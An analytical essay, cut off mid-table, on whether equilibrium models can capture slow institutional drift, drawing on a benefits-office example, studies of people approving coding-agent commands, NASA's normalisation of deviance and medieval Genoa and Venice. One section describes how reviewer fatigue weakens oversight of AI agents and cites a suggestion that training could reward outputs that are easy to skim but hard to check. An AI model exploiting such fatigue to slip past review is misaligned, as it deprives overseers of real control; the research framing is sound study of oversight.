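# Can equilibrium analysis describe the slow drift of institutions under AI?

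## What an equilibrium is, and why slow drift is hard to describe with one

In economics and game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by acting differently as long as everyone else carries on as before. Social scientists use the idea to explain why institutions last. A court, a currency or a rule about checking a colleague's work persists because each person involved does best by going along with it. The idea explains stability well, but critics have long complained that it explains less well how institutions change a little each year, each change building on earlier ones, until they operate quite differently from how they began. The complaint matters more now that firms and governments are handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), because human oversight of those decisions could weaken in this way.

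A benefits office might use an AI system to draft the letters that grant or refuse claims, with caseworkers approving them. In the first year a caseworker spends ten minutes checking each draft against the file. The drafts are mostly good, so she spends eight minutes the next year and six the year after. New colleagues pick up the pace from her. A decade later approval takes seconds, and hardly anyone in the office could write such a letter unaided. No manager ordered this, and there was no day on which the office stopped reviewing. Drift here means cumulative change in how an institution works that no one decides on as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over whole economies and states in a similarly unplanned way.

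### Strategic equilibrium

The basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced around 1950. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) describes it as an assignment of moves to players such that each would want to follow her own if she thought the others would follow theirs. Suppose the benefits office ranks its staff by letters approved per day. If everyone else approves letters in seconds, a careful reader drops to the bottom of the ranking, so she approves them in seconds too. The whole staff might prefer a slower office that wrongly refused fewer claims, but fast approval is still an equilibrium because the definition requires only that no one can gain by deviating alone.

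Farmer, a physicist, and Geanakoplos, an economist, trace the appeal of equilibrium models to a wish for simple theories that still take human reasoning into account. A modeller who knows what people want and what they can do doesn't need to catalogue their habits. It is harder to explain how people reach an equilibrium. For markets, the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras suggested a process of groping, in which prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply and fall wherever it falls short. Later analysis showed that this process can cycle without ever getting close to equilibrium. The other standard explanation is that everyone knows everyone else's situation, knows that everyone is rational, and works out the equilibrium. Neither explanation closely resembles the way caseworkers pick up a pace from one another.

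Two refinements of Nash's idea deal with time. Both treat a strategy as a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation that might arise. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after any history of play, including histories that never occur. This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose the office manager announces that she will dismiss anyone who approves a faulty letter. If the staff believe her, they read carefully and she never has to act, which can be a Nash equilibrium. But if replacing a caseworker would cost her more than the dismissal is worth, she would back down if someone did approve a faulty letter, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

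In a Markov perfect equilibrium, strategies depend only on the current state and are optimal from every state. The state consists of everything carried over from the past that still affects payoffs, such as skill, trust, or the strength of a norm. Each of these quantities is a state variable. Maskin and Tirole say the idea captures the principle that "bygones are bygones". Two offices with equally skilled staff and the same AI system should behave alike today, even if one lost its skill through years of neglect and the other through a round of layoffs.

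Much therefore depends on what the state includes. Maskin and Tirole observe that modellers had mostly decided this case by case, and they offer a general method for deriving the state from the payoffs. But the modeller still chooses the payoffs. If these include reviewers' skill as a fixed number, the model cannot represent drift in that skill, however fast it happens.

### A review decision, worked through

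The simplest equilibrium account of the office is a single inequality. Reviewing an AI output pays when

s × e × L > c,

where s is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, e the error rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a review. Take s = 0.8, e = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 2. A review then brings an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 at a cost of 2, so the caseworker reviews. If the AI system improves, the benefit shrinks, and once e falls below 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 0.025 she does better to approve unread. Economists call this kind of exercise comparative statics: change one condition, work out the new equilibrium, and compare it with the old one. It explains something real, since oversight can lapse without laziness or bad faith when it stops being worth its cost.

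Adding a second caseworker turns the decision into a game. Both see the same letters and care about the same loss, and each catches errors independently. One review lowers the error rate to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so a second would reduce the expected loss by only 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than the cost of the review. Each therefore wants to review only if the other does not. In one equilibrium the first caseworker does all the reviewing, and in another the second does. In a third, each reviews a random five letters in eight. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium occurs, but seniority might, or who was on holiday in the first week. The economist W. Brian Arthur considers static equilibrium analysis generally weak at selecting among several equilibria and at handling how people form expectations. He proposes studying the equilibrium as it forms.

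Even for a lone caseworker, the inequality leaves out most of what an observer of drift would want to know. The caseworker's s presumably came to be 0.8 through training and years of writing letters by hand, neither of which appears in the inequality. It also omits anything that might change s, although s plainly does change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people approved a coding agent's commands one by one, and those who met a dangerous command late in a session caught it less often than those who met it early. If e drops from 0.05 to 0.02, the equilibrium changes from review to no review, but the inequality doesn't show whether the office would take a week or fifteen years to make that change.

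The physicist Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, makes this the centre of his case against the method. Comparative statics assumes that equilibrium re-establishes itself at once after every shock, which lets the analyst skip both the adjustment and the history that preceded it. His simplest picture of adjustment has the quantity that goes missing. Let x be the distance of some variable from its equilibrium value, and let a pull of strength κ draw it back while random shocks push it about:

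dx/dt = −κx + random shocks.

The typical return time is 1/κ, which is two years when κ is 0.5 per year and fifty years when κ is 0.02 per year. The equilibrium, x = 0, is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows only the equilibrium can't work out how long the return takes. As κ approaches zero, the return time and the size of the fluctuations both grow without limit.

The shortcut is acceptable when the adjustment being studied is fast compared with other changes. Bouchaud borrows Richard Feynman's remark that a system is in equilibrium when all the fast things have happened and the slow things have not. If caseworkers respond to a new bonus within weeks while their skill changes over years, an analyst can safely treat the response to the bonus as complete, but not the change in skill. Bouchaud goes further and puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that a large economy settles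 quickly into one stable equilibrium. His evidence for this is suggestive at best. It consists largely of swings in prices and output that look too big for the news behind them, and very little of it concerns institutions that erode over decades. He also concedes that the data have not yet clearly confirmed any precise prediction of the non-equilibrium models he favours.

### Rest points and equilibrium paths

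Part of the disagreement is about what "equilibrium" means. In *Equations vs. Maps*, Pangallo surveyed economists on this and got incompatible answers; some held that the term has no general meaning. Three meanings need separate names in a discussion of drift. A strategic equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This covers Nash equilibrium and its refinements. A rest point, or steady state, is a state that a process does not leave after reaching it. It need not involve players; a ball lying at the bottom of a bowl is at a rest point. An equilibrium path is the sequence of states that occurs when all players follow their equilibrium strategies, and the state may change at every step.

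Economists in the 1930s tended to take "equilibrium" to mean "at rest". By the late 1970s, economists routinely applied the word to economies that fluctuated from year to year, meaning only that at each date people did the best they could and markets cleared. This later meaning is now standard. Sargent (2025), in *Macroeconomics after Lucas*, describes equilibrium Markov processes, which are moving paths of this sort, as the basis of much applied dynamic economics. The objection that equilibrium models cannot contain change therefore applies to the older meaning, which most economists gave up long ago.

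The office example illustrates all three meanings. Suppose that, because staff no longer write letters themselves, their skill s falls by a tenth of its value each year whatever they do, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic easy. It falls from 0.8 to 0.72, then 0.65, reaching 0.43 after six years and 0.38 after seven. With e, L and c at their original values, reviewing is worthwhile as long as s is above 0.4, so the caseworker keeps reviewing through the sixth year and stops in the seventh. Each choice is the best available to her, even if she looks further ahead, because nothing she does affects next year's skill. The rule "review if s is above 0.4" is therefore a strategic equilibrium, specifically a Markov perfect one, and the decline in skill is its equilibrium path. The rest point is s = 0, which the office approaches but never reaches.

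So an equilibrium model can describe drift, as long as the modeller includes the drifting quantity. Alfred Marshall took this approach more than a century ago. He let an industry's price settle for a given productive capacity, then let capacity grow or shrink in response to that price, which produced a series of short-run equilibria. Economic historians who study medieval Genoa call such slow conditions quasi-parameters when the institution itself changes them. In Pangallo's terminology, the office model is a hybrid. He uses "equilibrium" when a modeller finds a variable by solving equations, as with the review decision, and "nonequilibrium" when a variable follows directly from others, as this year's skill follows from last year's. He allows that one model can contain both.

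Adding time to an equilibrium model is not enough if all the change comes from outside the model. Farmer and Geanakoplos describe how financial theory extended the one-period model with a tree of possible future states, such as the weather or political events. These states affect the economy without being affected by it. In the office, by contrast, the daily practice of approving drafts wears the skill away.

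If a year of reviewing instead restores s towards 0.8, while a year without it still reduces s by a tenth, and caseworkers weigh only the current year's benefits and drawbacks, the process now has two rest points, at 0.8 and at zero. Both are attractors, meaning long-run outcomes toward which the process moves. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. With the error rate at 0.05, offices that start with s above 0.4 recover to 0.8, and offices that start below 0.4 decline towards zero.

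Suppose next that the AI system's error rate drops to 0.02. A review is then worth only 1.6, less than it costs, so the caseworkers stop reviewing. Later the office takes on a type of claim that the system handles badly, and the error rate returns to 0.05. If the low error rate lasted six years, s has fallen to 0.43, a review is worth 2.13, and the staff resume and regain their skill. If it lasted seven, a review is worth 1.91 and they never resume, even though the low error rate that led them to stop has ended. The error rate, the loss and the cost of a review are the same in both cases, which differ only by one extra year without reviews. (A caseworker who looked ahead might review at a small loss to stay in practice, which would move the boundary below 0.4.) This is path dependence, which Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* as the dependence of outcomes on earlier outcomes and not simply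 on current conditions.

### Four questions for a model of drift

The caseworkers chose each year whether to review, but nobody chose the decline, and they may or may not have seen it coming. In the standard dynamic models that Farmer and Geanakoplos describe, people know every possible branch of the future, its probability, and the prices they would find there. Everyone in such a model foresees the drift, but nobody can profitably resist it alone. In other models, people respond to last year's results and the outcome surprises them. The difference matters for the remedy, because better information could help an office that was surprised by the decline but would not help one that foresaw it.

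A model can also include a stock that accumulates over time, such as skill, trust, the number of users of a technology, or the delegation level, which is the share of tasks or decisions that people have handed to AI. Without such a stock, each period starts afresh and any trend must come from outside the model.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes between two ways history may matter. It may affect what happens along the way, or it may affect the long-run distribution of outcomes. In his example from early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man served about equally often. A high starting skill only delays the final outcome in the first version of the office, where skill decays regardless, but it can change that outcome in the version with two attractors. Page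 warns that evidence of the first kind of dependence does not establish the second. The two are easy to confuse in accounts of institutional decline, since it is much easier to show that each step led to the next than to show that a different beginning would have led elsewhere.

The final question is whether the model specifies how fast change happens. Many dynamic models run in periods that could be days or decades. Bouchaud illustrates the problem with diamond, which should turn into graphite but does so too slowly to matter in practice. In the office example, reviewing stops in the seventh year if skill decays by a tenth a year and in the fourteenth if it decays by a twentieth, though the threshold is 0.4 in both cases.

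These answers determine what policy advice a model can support. The static inequality tells a regulator about incentives. Review becomes worthwhile again if liability rules raise L or better tools lower c. A model of the process adds timing, stocks and thresholds. In the office whose good spell lasted seven years, raising L from 100 to 105 at that point is enough to restart reviewing, and the extra liability can lapse once practice has rebuilt the staff's skill. If the regulator waits ten more years, s will have fallen to 0.13 and L will have to reach about 300. Requiring staff to review enough letters during the good years to stay in practice would have kept s up without any change in liability. But all these dates and amounts depend on how fast skill decays, which has to be measured.

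## People reviewing the work of AI agents: how oversight weakens in practice

Programmers who supervise coding agents leave a detailed record of how people's review of AI changes with use. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on someone's computer. Many agents ask for permission before running a command that could change or delete something. The agent's developer can therefore count how often people approve these requests, and an experimenter can insert a command that nobody should approve.

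### Approvals over a session and over months

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran an approval experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more requests. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so the low overall rate may exaggerate how careless people are with their own files. The drop during sessions is harder to explain that way, because testers had just as little at stake early on.

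Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93% and attributes it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. High approval rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless, and the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that the agents got better. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they still read some of what they are asked to approve.

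Many users seem to have stopped reading permission requests. In a user study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests, and three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

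Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows usage over a longer period. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rises gradually with experience, to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Part of the rise may come from people changing a default setting they never liked, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

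Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. That may be right, but someone who approves each step in advance has little need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if total attention fell. And about a sixth of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

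In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers. It cited the 97% approval rate and its own experiment, in which the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that had got past most of the testers. By June, about half of the users active in the command-line version had already written a rule that let some commands run without asking them, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The habit of approving almost everything, which nobody had chosen as a policy, became part of the case for a deliberate policy change. A model of drift that covers only unplanned steps would leave out that change.

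### Whether reviewers notice

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking properly. Much of what they described was sensible: they checked important work, skimmed the rest, and saw less point in checking after repeated good results. One participant checked the system's work until satisfied with it, then handed the job over. Others hadn't noticed that they were checking less. One said that when busy they "might not even realize" it, and another started paying attention again only when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

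The same researchers then watched 36 programmers complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed the supplied checks, and some passed them but contained a silent defect. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

The reviewers had rarely skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those they only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own work without saying what to look for. An office that counts completed reviews could therefore see a steady number while the reviews caught fewer and fewer defects. Skill in the programming language helped people find the defects, but experience with AI agents didn't.

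### Fatigue and feedback

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what fatigue implies for the number of actions a person should review. This is a simulation, with no human reviewers. A filter scores 125 agent actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, who catches every dangerous action until the workload passes a capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

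r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, reliability is down to 60% by the 45th review and reaches 20% at the 65th. If the filter sends everything to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. If it sends only 64% of actions, 42% get through. The filter now misses some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer is fresher for the others. With C = 50 the best share to send is 72%.

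As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's experiment supports the downward slope but not the starting point, because its testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. A modeller can easily include this kind of fatigue in an equilibrium analysis by adding workload as a state variable and working out the best share to send for review. Fatigue also tends to pass with rest, so a decline that continues for years must have a cause that carries over from one day to the next.

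In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose two things that could carry over from one round of review to the next: the reviewer's skill, which fades when an agent does the work, and the agent's behaviour. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens the next round of review. The drafts would then become harder to check, in addition to the changes in the reviewers already seen among the caseworkers in the benefits office. This is a position paper with no new data, and it presents the loop as a possibility.

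### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known account of standards slipping inside an organisation concerns NASA, the American space agency. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

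After studying the archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch Challenger to what she called the normalisation of deviance. Many people had instead concluded that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, points out that the engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves recommended flying with damaged seals in earlier years. Managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could also have waited until the afternoon, when warmer weather was forecast.

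Vaughan describes a repeating process. A shuttle comes back with damage that the engineers did not predict, and they treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it, find a plausible cause, and conclude that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. They then formally record the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flies again and returns safely. When worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted, although the original design allowed for none, and raise the limit a little further. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one because it set the precedent for the others. Each decision looked routine, and the participants saw the overall direction only in hindsight.

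The warnings were also hard to interpret. Flights with damage alternated with flights without any, so repairs seemed to have worked. The worst damage before 1986 followed an unusually cold spell, which the engineers did not expect to recur. By mid-1985 there was erosion on every flight, but a new procedure for positioning the seals made erosion more likely, so the erosion seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint. When the contractor's engineers finally advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, some of their charts reused data that had supported earlier launches. NASA's managers demanded the rigorous numerical proof its rules normally required, and the engineers didn't have it. Vaughan describes the years of decisions as conformity because people were following the rules.

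Outside review did not stop the drift. In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds much the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, this time with debris from insulating foam. NASA's senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for information, so they approved each step. Vaughan also notes that attention to safety usually fades after an accident as daily work takes over. She can't say how much this mattered at NASA, where budget decisions also undid some of the reforms.

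Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process because they largely define and run their own safety evaluations. Their historical cases are all famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. They also call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is too strong, because the absence of disaster is evidence of safety, though weak evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*, but a one-in-twenty chance of disaster on every flight would still produce 24 safe returns about 29% of the time.

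### Two explanations for the same decline

Reviewers who check less may be responding sensibly to AI systems that make fewer mistakes. The review inequality from the benefits office covers this case, and a small addition extends it to learning. Suppose a programmer starts with an estimated error rate of 0.05, as if she had already seen one bad command in twenty. After n harmless commands, her estimate is 1/(20 + n). With the office's numbers (s = 0.8, L = 100, c = 2), reading a command is worthwhile only while that estimate is above 0.025, so she stops reading after 20 harmless commands. On these invented numbers, a careful learner would be approving commands unread well before the 50th request. The drop in Anthropic's experiment therefore doesn't show that the testers were irrational, even though they were wrong about the command that mattered.

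Describing Vaughan's mechanism requires a different rule. Let T be the worst damage that the engineers have accepted so far, and suppose they accept anything up to T + d, where d is a margin that seems too small to argue about. Any worse damage they accept becomes the new T. After ten rounds, the limit may have risen by 10d, although no single decision raised it by more than d. The rule does not depend on error rates, losses or the effort of review. T can rise even if the equipment does not improve, and the rule never lowers it.

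An equilibrium modeller can still include T, as long as breaking with precedent has a downside for someone. At NASA it did, because an engineer who wanted to stop a flight needed numbers to overturn a judgement that colleagues had already signed. Going along with the precedent could be each engineer's best choice given what the others were doing. Vaughan's finding that the participants didn't see where they were heading is harder to include. In the standard dynamic models, people foresee the whole path, so the modeller would have to replace that assumption with a specific account of what the engineers failed to notice.

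### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations make similar predictions while AI systems are improving, but different ones after something goes wrong. Suppose the programmer sees one visible failure after 50 harmless commands. Her estimate of the chance of an error rises from 1/70 to 2/71, or about 0.028, so reading commands is worth the effort again and remains so for roughly the next nine harmless ones. More generally, if she thought errors less likely than not, a failure followed by one success leaves her estimate higher than it was before the failure. Someone acting from habit may be startled by the failure but stop reading commands again almost at once.

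Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 50% of silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 9% when one correct task came in between. That looks more like habit than learning. However, the 9% is one defect out of 11, from six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. It is also well below the 39% caught when the silent defect came before the visible failure. A return to old habits should have brought programmers back to about that level, so chance or tiredness probably played a part. Another result fits learning better. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because their checks were better aimed, though practice may account for some of the increase.

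A stronger test would be to raise an AI system's error rate after a long period of good performance and see whether reviewers start checking its output carefully again. The experimenter would have to tell them about the change, since people who no longer read the output may not notice it. The experimenter would also need to measure skill separately. In the benefits office, caseworkers who had not reviewed for seven years did not start again when errors rose, and this was the correct response to their loss of skill. Asking reviewers to check a sample as carefully as they can would show whether they can still find the errors.

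Comparing groups with different pasts would test precedent more directly. Two teams could have equal skill, the same AI system, the same information about its errors and the same payoffs, while one inherits several years of lenient decisions. A Markov perfect equilibrium implies that the teams should behave alike. If the team with the lenient record reviewed the AI's work less closely, that would suggest that precedent matters, or that the modeller left out some penalty for departing from it.

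An organisation could also have its reviewers judge the same set of old cases every year. Reviewers who are only saving effort might open fewer files, but they should still call the same letter faulty when asked to read it. If they begin to pass letters that they failed five years earlier, and the official rules haven't changed, then the standard they apply has changed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations could track review times, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. Fewer overrulings could mean either a better agent or less attentive reviewers. Planted errors are more informative because the organisation knows how many there are, although reviewers who know about them have an extra reason to look for errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start aiming for good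 scores instead of careful review.

Usage logs already contain some natural experiments. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. That counts against the idea that people respond immediately to better AI, but slow learning, more ambitious tasks and changes in who uses the product could all produce the same smooth rise. It would be more useful to know whether people who use automatic approval switch it off after a serious mistake, and for how long. If they do, telling reviewers promptly about errors may be enough to restore scrutiny. If they soon switch it back on while the errors continue, an organisation would also need a fixed standard to return to, such as the set of old cases.

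## Medieval Genoa and Venice: institutions that change the conditions they rest on

Over seven years of approving AI drafts, the caseworkers in the benefits office lost the skill that had made checking worthwhile, and then they stopped checking. Their incentives explain what they decided each year, but the way the office worked changed those incentives. Theorists who treat institutions as equilibria have trouble explaining cases like this, because nobody in an equilibrium has a reason to be the first to change, so any change must start outside the institution, such as with an invasion or a new technology. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) accept that this follows from the usual definition and propose a solution that still uses game theory.

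### Conditions that an institution changes

A game-theoretic model contains variables, which the players' choices determine, and parameters, which the modeller takes as given. Payoffs, wealth and the number of players are typical parameters. Greif and Laitin add a third category, the quasi-parameter, which is a condition that an analyst can treat as fixed when asking whether people will follow an institution's rules this year, but that the institution slowly changes. Their examples include wealth, identity, ability and where people live.

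The new category lets them distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. An institution is self-enforcing if each party finds it best to follow it, given what the others are expected to do. It is self-reinforcing if its side effects widen the range of circumstances in which it would be self-enforcing, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. A self-undermining institution can look stable because people follow it as before, but a smaller shock would now be enough to end it, and if the narrowing continues, it will eventually fail without any shock.

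Self-reinforcing institutions don't necessarily work well. Greif and Laitin give the example of public pensions, which help people live longer and may lead them to have fewer children, since they no longer need children to support them in old age. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the scheme becomes a worse deal, but political support for it grows because pensioners make up a larger share of voters.

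### Why people carry on as before

Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people often don't adjust gradually as the conditions behind an institution shift.

People may keep behaving in the same way after conditions change for three reasons. The first is limited knowledge. Most people can't observe the conditions that make their behaviour sensible, so they rely on established rules to predict what others will do. As long as others behave as expected, their best guess is that nothing has changed. The second is scarce attention, which people save by not rethinking familiar choices. Someone who does notice a shift may also have no incentive to tell anyone. The third is coordination. Even if everyone sees that conditions have changed, several new ways of behaving might work if enough people adopted them. Without a shared expectation about which one others will choose, each person's safest choice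 is to keep behaving as before.

Greif and Laitin therefore expect long periods of unchanged behaviour followed by an apparently abrupt break, often in a crisis that reveals how far conditions have changed. In their account, people then usually patch the old institution or build a new one from its parts, as the Genoese did.

### Genoa: peace between armed clans

Genoa and Venice were the most successful Italian trading cities of the later Middle Ages. In both, powerful clans agreed to cooperate politically because they could make more money together, and an oligarchy chose the city's leaders. Yet Venice largely kept political order, while Genoa repeatedly fell into civil war.

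Greif tells the Genoese story in more detail in *Building a State*, a chapter of his 2006 book on medieval trade. Shortly after 1096, the residents formed a self-governing commune headed by elected consuls. Two clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, had most of the ships, soldiers and money. The city lived at first mainly on piracy and later on trading privileges, which were ports, customs reductions and legal rights that foreign rulers granted to cities whose naval support they wanted. No authority stood above the clans. Each expected the other to seize the city if it could, and each held back from attacking because the other was armed and a war would end their profitable joint raids.

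A stripped-down version of Greif's model shows what this peace depended on. Let W be the value of all future income from privileges, which the clans share equally in peacetime and the winner of a war takes whole. Let q be an attacker's chance of winning, F the cost of fighting, and J the value to each clan of future joint raids. A clan gets W/2 + J from peace and expects qW − F from attacking, so it attacks if

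(q − ½) × W > J + F.

If q is 0.6 and J + F is 10, peace holds as long as W is below 100. Every new privilege increases W. It also reduces J, because the Genoese could not raid a ruler who had granted them one. As the city gets richer, the clans can keep the peace only by spending more on arms, which makes an attack more expensive or less likely to succeed.

This gives the clans a reason to turn down profitable trade, and the records suggest that they did. By 1154 the smaller city of Pisa, with at most 60% of Genoa's population and no better location, held privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa had comparatively few. A single clan dominated Pisa and could pursue trade without worrying about a rival at home. In Genoa the two big clans served together as consuls between 1102 and 1105 and then stopped. The Maneciano gained control of the city's possessions in the East and largely withdrew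 from the consulate after 1122. The Carmadino took over and looked for privileges in the West, with little success. One comparison can't rule out other explanations, but it is hard to see why merchants would otherwise have passed up so much profit.

In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to bring the northern Italian cities back under his control. A clan that won a civil war in Genoa would now have had to face him with a weakened city. If that meant a one-in-four chance of losing everything it had won, the expected value of an attack in the example would fall from 0.6W to 0.45W, which is less than the half share the clan already had, however rich the city became. Members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years. Genoa won privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean, and within a decade its recorded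 long-distance trade peaked at fourteen times its 1155 level.

In 1164 the emperor, distracted by a new civil war in Germany, failed to arrive for a joint campaign, and the threat seemed to be over. Outside conditions were the same as before 1154, when Genoa was at peace, but the city was now much richer. If W had risen to 200 in the example, an attack would bring a gain of 20 against a loss of 10. The clans went to war that year. Wealth is the clearest of Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameters because the peace produced it and it made the peace harder to keep. They also list the clans' networks of clients, their members' loyalty and the norm of avenging an insult. Mutual deterrence encouraged all three.

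### The podestà

The second round of fighting ended in 1194, when another emperor, Henry VI, wanted Genoa's fleet and pressed the clans to settle. They agreed to put the city under a podestà, an outsider who brought his own soldiers and served for about a year as its military leader, judge and administrator.

The podestà had to be strong enough to help a clan under attack defeat its attacker, but too weak to take the city. The Genoese paid him well at the end of his term, which gave him a reason to keep both sides intact, because a clan that had won outright would no longer need to pay him. He would fight an attacker only if the clan under attack fought too, which gave that clan a reason to fight. To stop him from growing close to either side, the city forbade him and his relatives to marry, trade or socialise with the Genoese, and auditors examined his conduct before he left.

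Genoa's podestà system lasted until 1339, and by 1314 the city's trade was more than 46 times its 1160 level. But a podestà could only balance the clans, and each still needed to be about as strong as its rival, so they kept building fortified houses and recruiting clients. Smaller families joined larger ones under a common surname in groups called *alberghi*, while prosperous commoners formed their own armed factions. Feuds became so dangerous that clans asked the pope for permission to build private churches. In one notary's register from 1155–64, merchants signed 88% of overseas contracts in public places such as markets and churches. In another register, from 1186, they signed 90% in private places, mostly their own homes, so the retreat from public life had begun before the podestà arrived. In the two centuries after 1339, Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars.

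### Venice: peace without an arms race

Venice's clans had also fought for centuries, in their case over the office of doge, the city's ruler. When the Byzantine navy declined in the eleventh century, the Venetians had much more to gain from working together. The new regime rested on a different expectation, that all the other clans would unite against any clan that tried to take over.

Venice gave every important clan a reason to support its political system by limiting the doge's power and sharing the profits of office among them, whatever their military strength. To choose a doge, it drew thirty names by lot from the Great Council, which was open to all adult nobles, and then put the choice through nine more rounds of lots and delegation. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and nobody could vote on a relative. Other offices were numerous and had short terms, so most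 clans could expect a turn.

A Venetian clan therefore gained little from towers, clients or a reputation for revenge. Greif and Laitin argue that clan loyalties weakened and that people came to think of themselves as Venetians. Growing wealth also had the opposite effect from the one it had in Genoa. More trade meant a larger income for every clan to defend, so it gave them stronger reasons to protect the regime. (The regime did not stay equally open, however. From about 1300, a group of rich merchant families increasingly closed it to others.)

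Two cities are a small sample, and they didn't start out alike. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice may have had a more equal distribution of wealth and arms among its clans, an older tradition of central office and a series of able leaders. Any of these might have kept the peace without much self-reinforcement. The changes within Genoa are better evidence than the comparison with Venice, because the same clans kept the peace before 1154 and fought after 1164, with no emperor threatening them at either time.

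### If people see it coming

Greif and Laitin also model the idea as a simple repeated game. Two players each earn b in every round that they cooperate. A player who cheats gains an extra g once, after which cooperation ends and both earn nothing. If they value each round half as much as the one before, cooperation is worth keeping as long as b is at least g. In one example, g is 5 and b starts at 12 but falls by 1 with each round of cooperation. Players who don't notice the decline assume in each round that b will stay the same, so they cooperate for eight rounds and stop in the ninth, when b has fallen to 4.

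If both sides know about the decline from the start, they never cooperate. They know that cooperation will end by the ninth round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the eighth. That makes cheating the best choice in the seventh round too, and so on back to the first. The same institution would have lasted for years if neither side had understood that it would decline.

That result is extreme because the decline is certain and the players can only cooperate or cheat. The Genoese clans had other options. They seem to have understood that wealth would make their peace harder to keep, and they responded by forgoing new privileges and later by hiring a podestà. Still, the game gives reason to doubt the common assumption that people would protect an institution if they knew it was eroding, because whether they would depends on what else they can do about it.

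### The benefits office again

The office's practice of having an AI system draft letters and caseworkers check them can be self-undermining in the same way. Skill is a quasi-parameter here because caseworkers lose it when they stop writing letters themselves. The table uses the original numbers (e = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 2) and the same loss of a tenth of s each year.

| Years since staff stopped writing letters | Skill (s) | Value of a review | Lowest error rate at which a review pays |
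|---|---|---|---|
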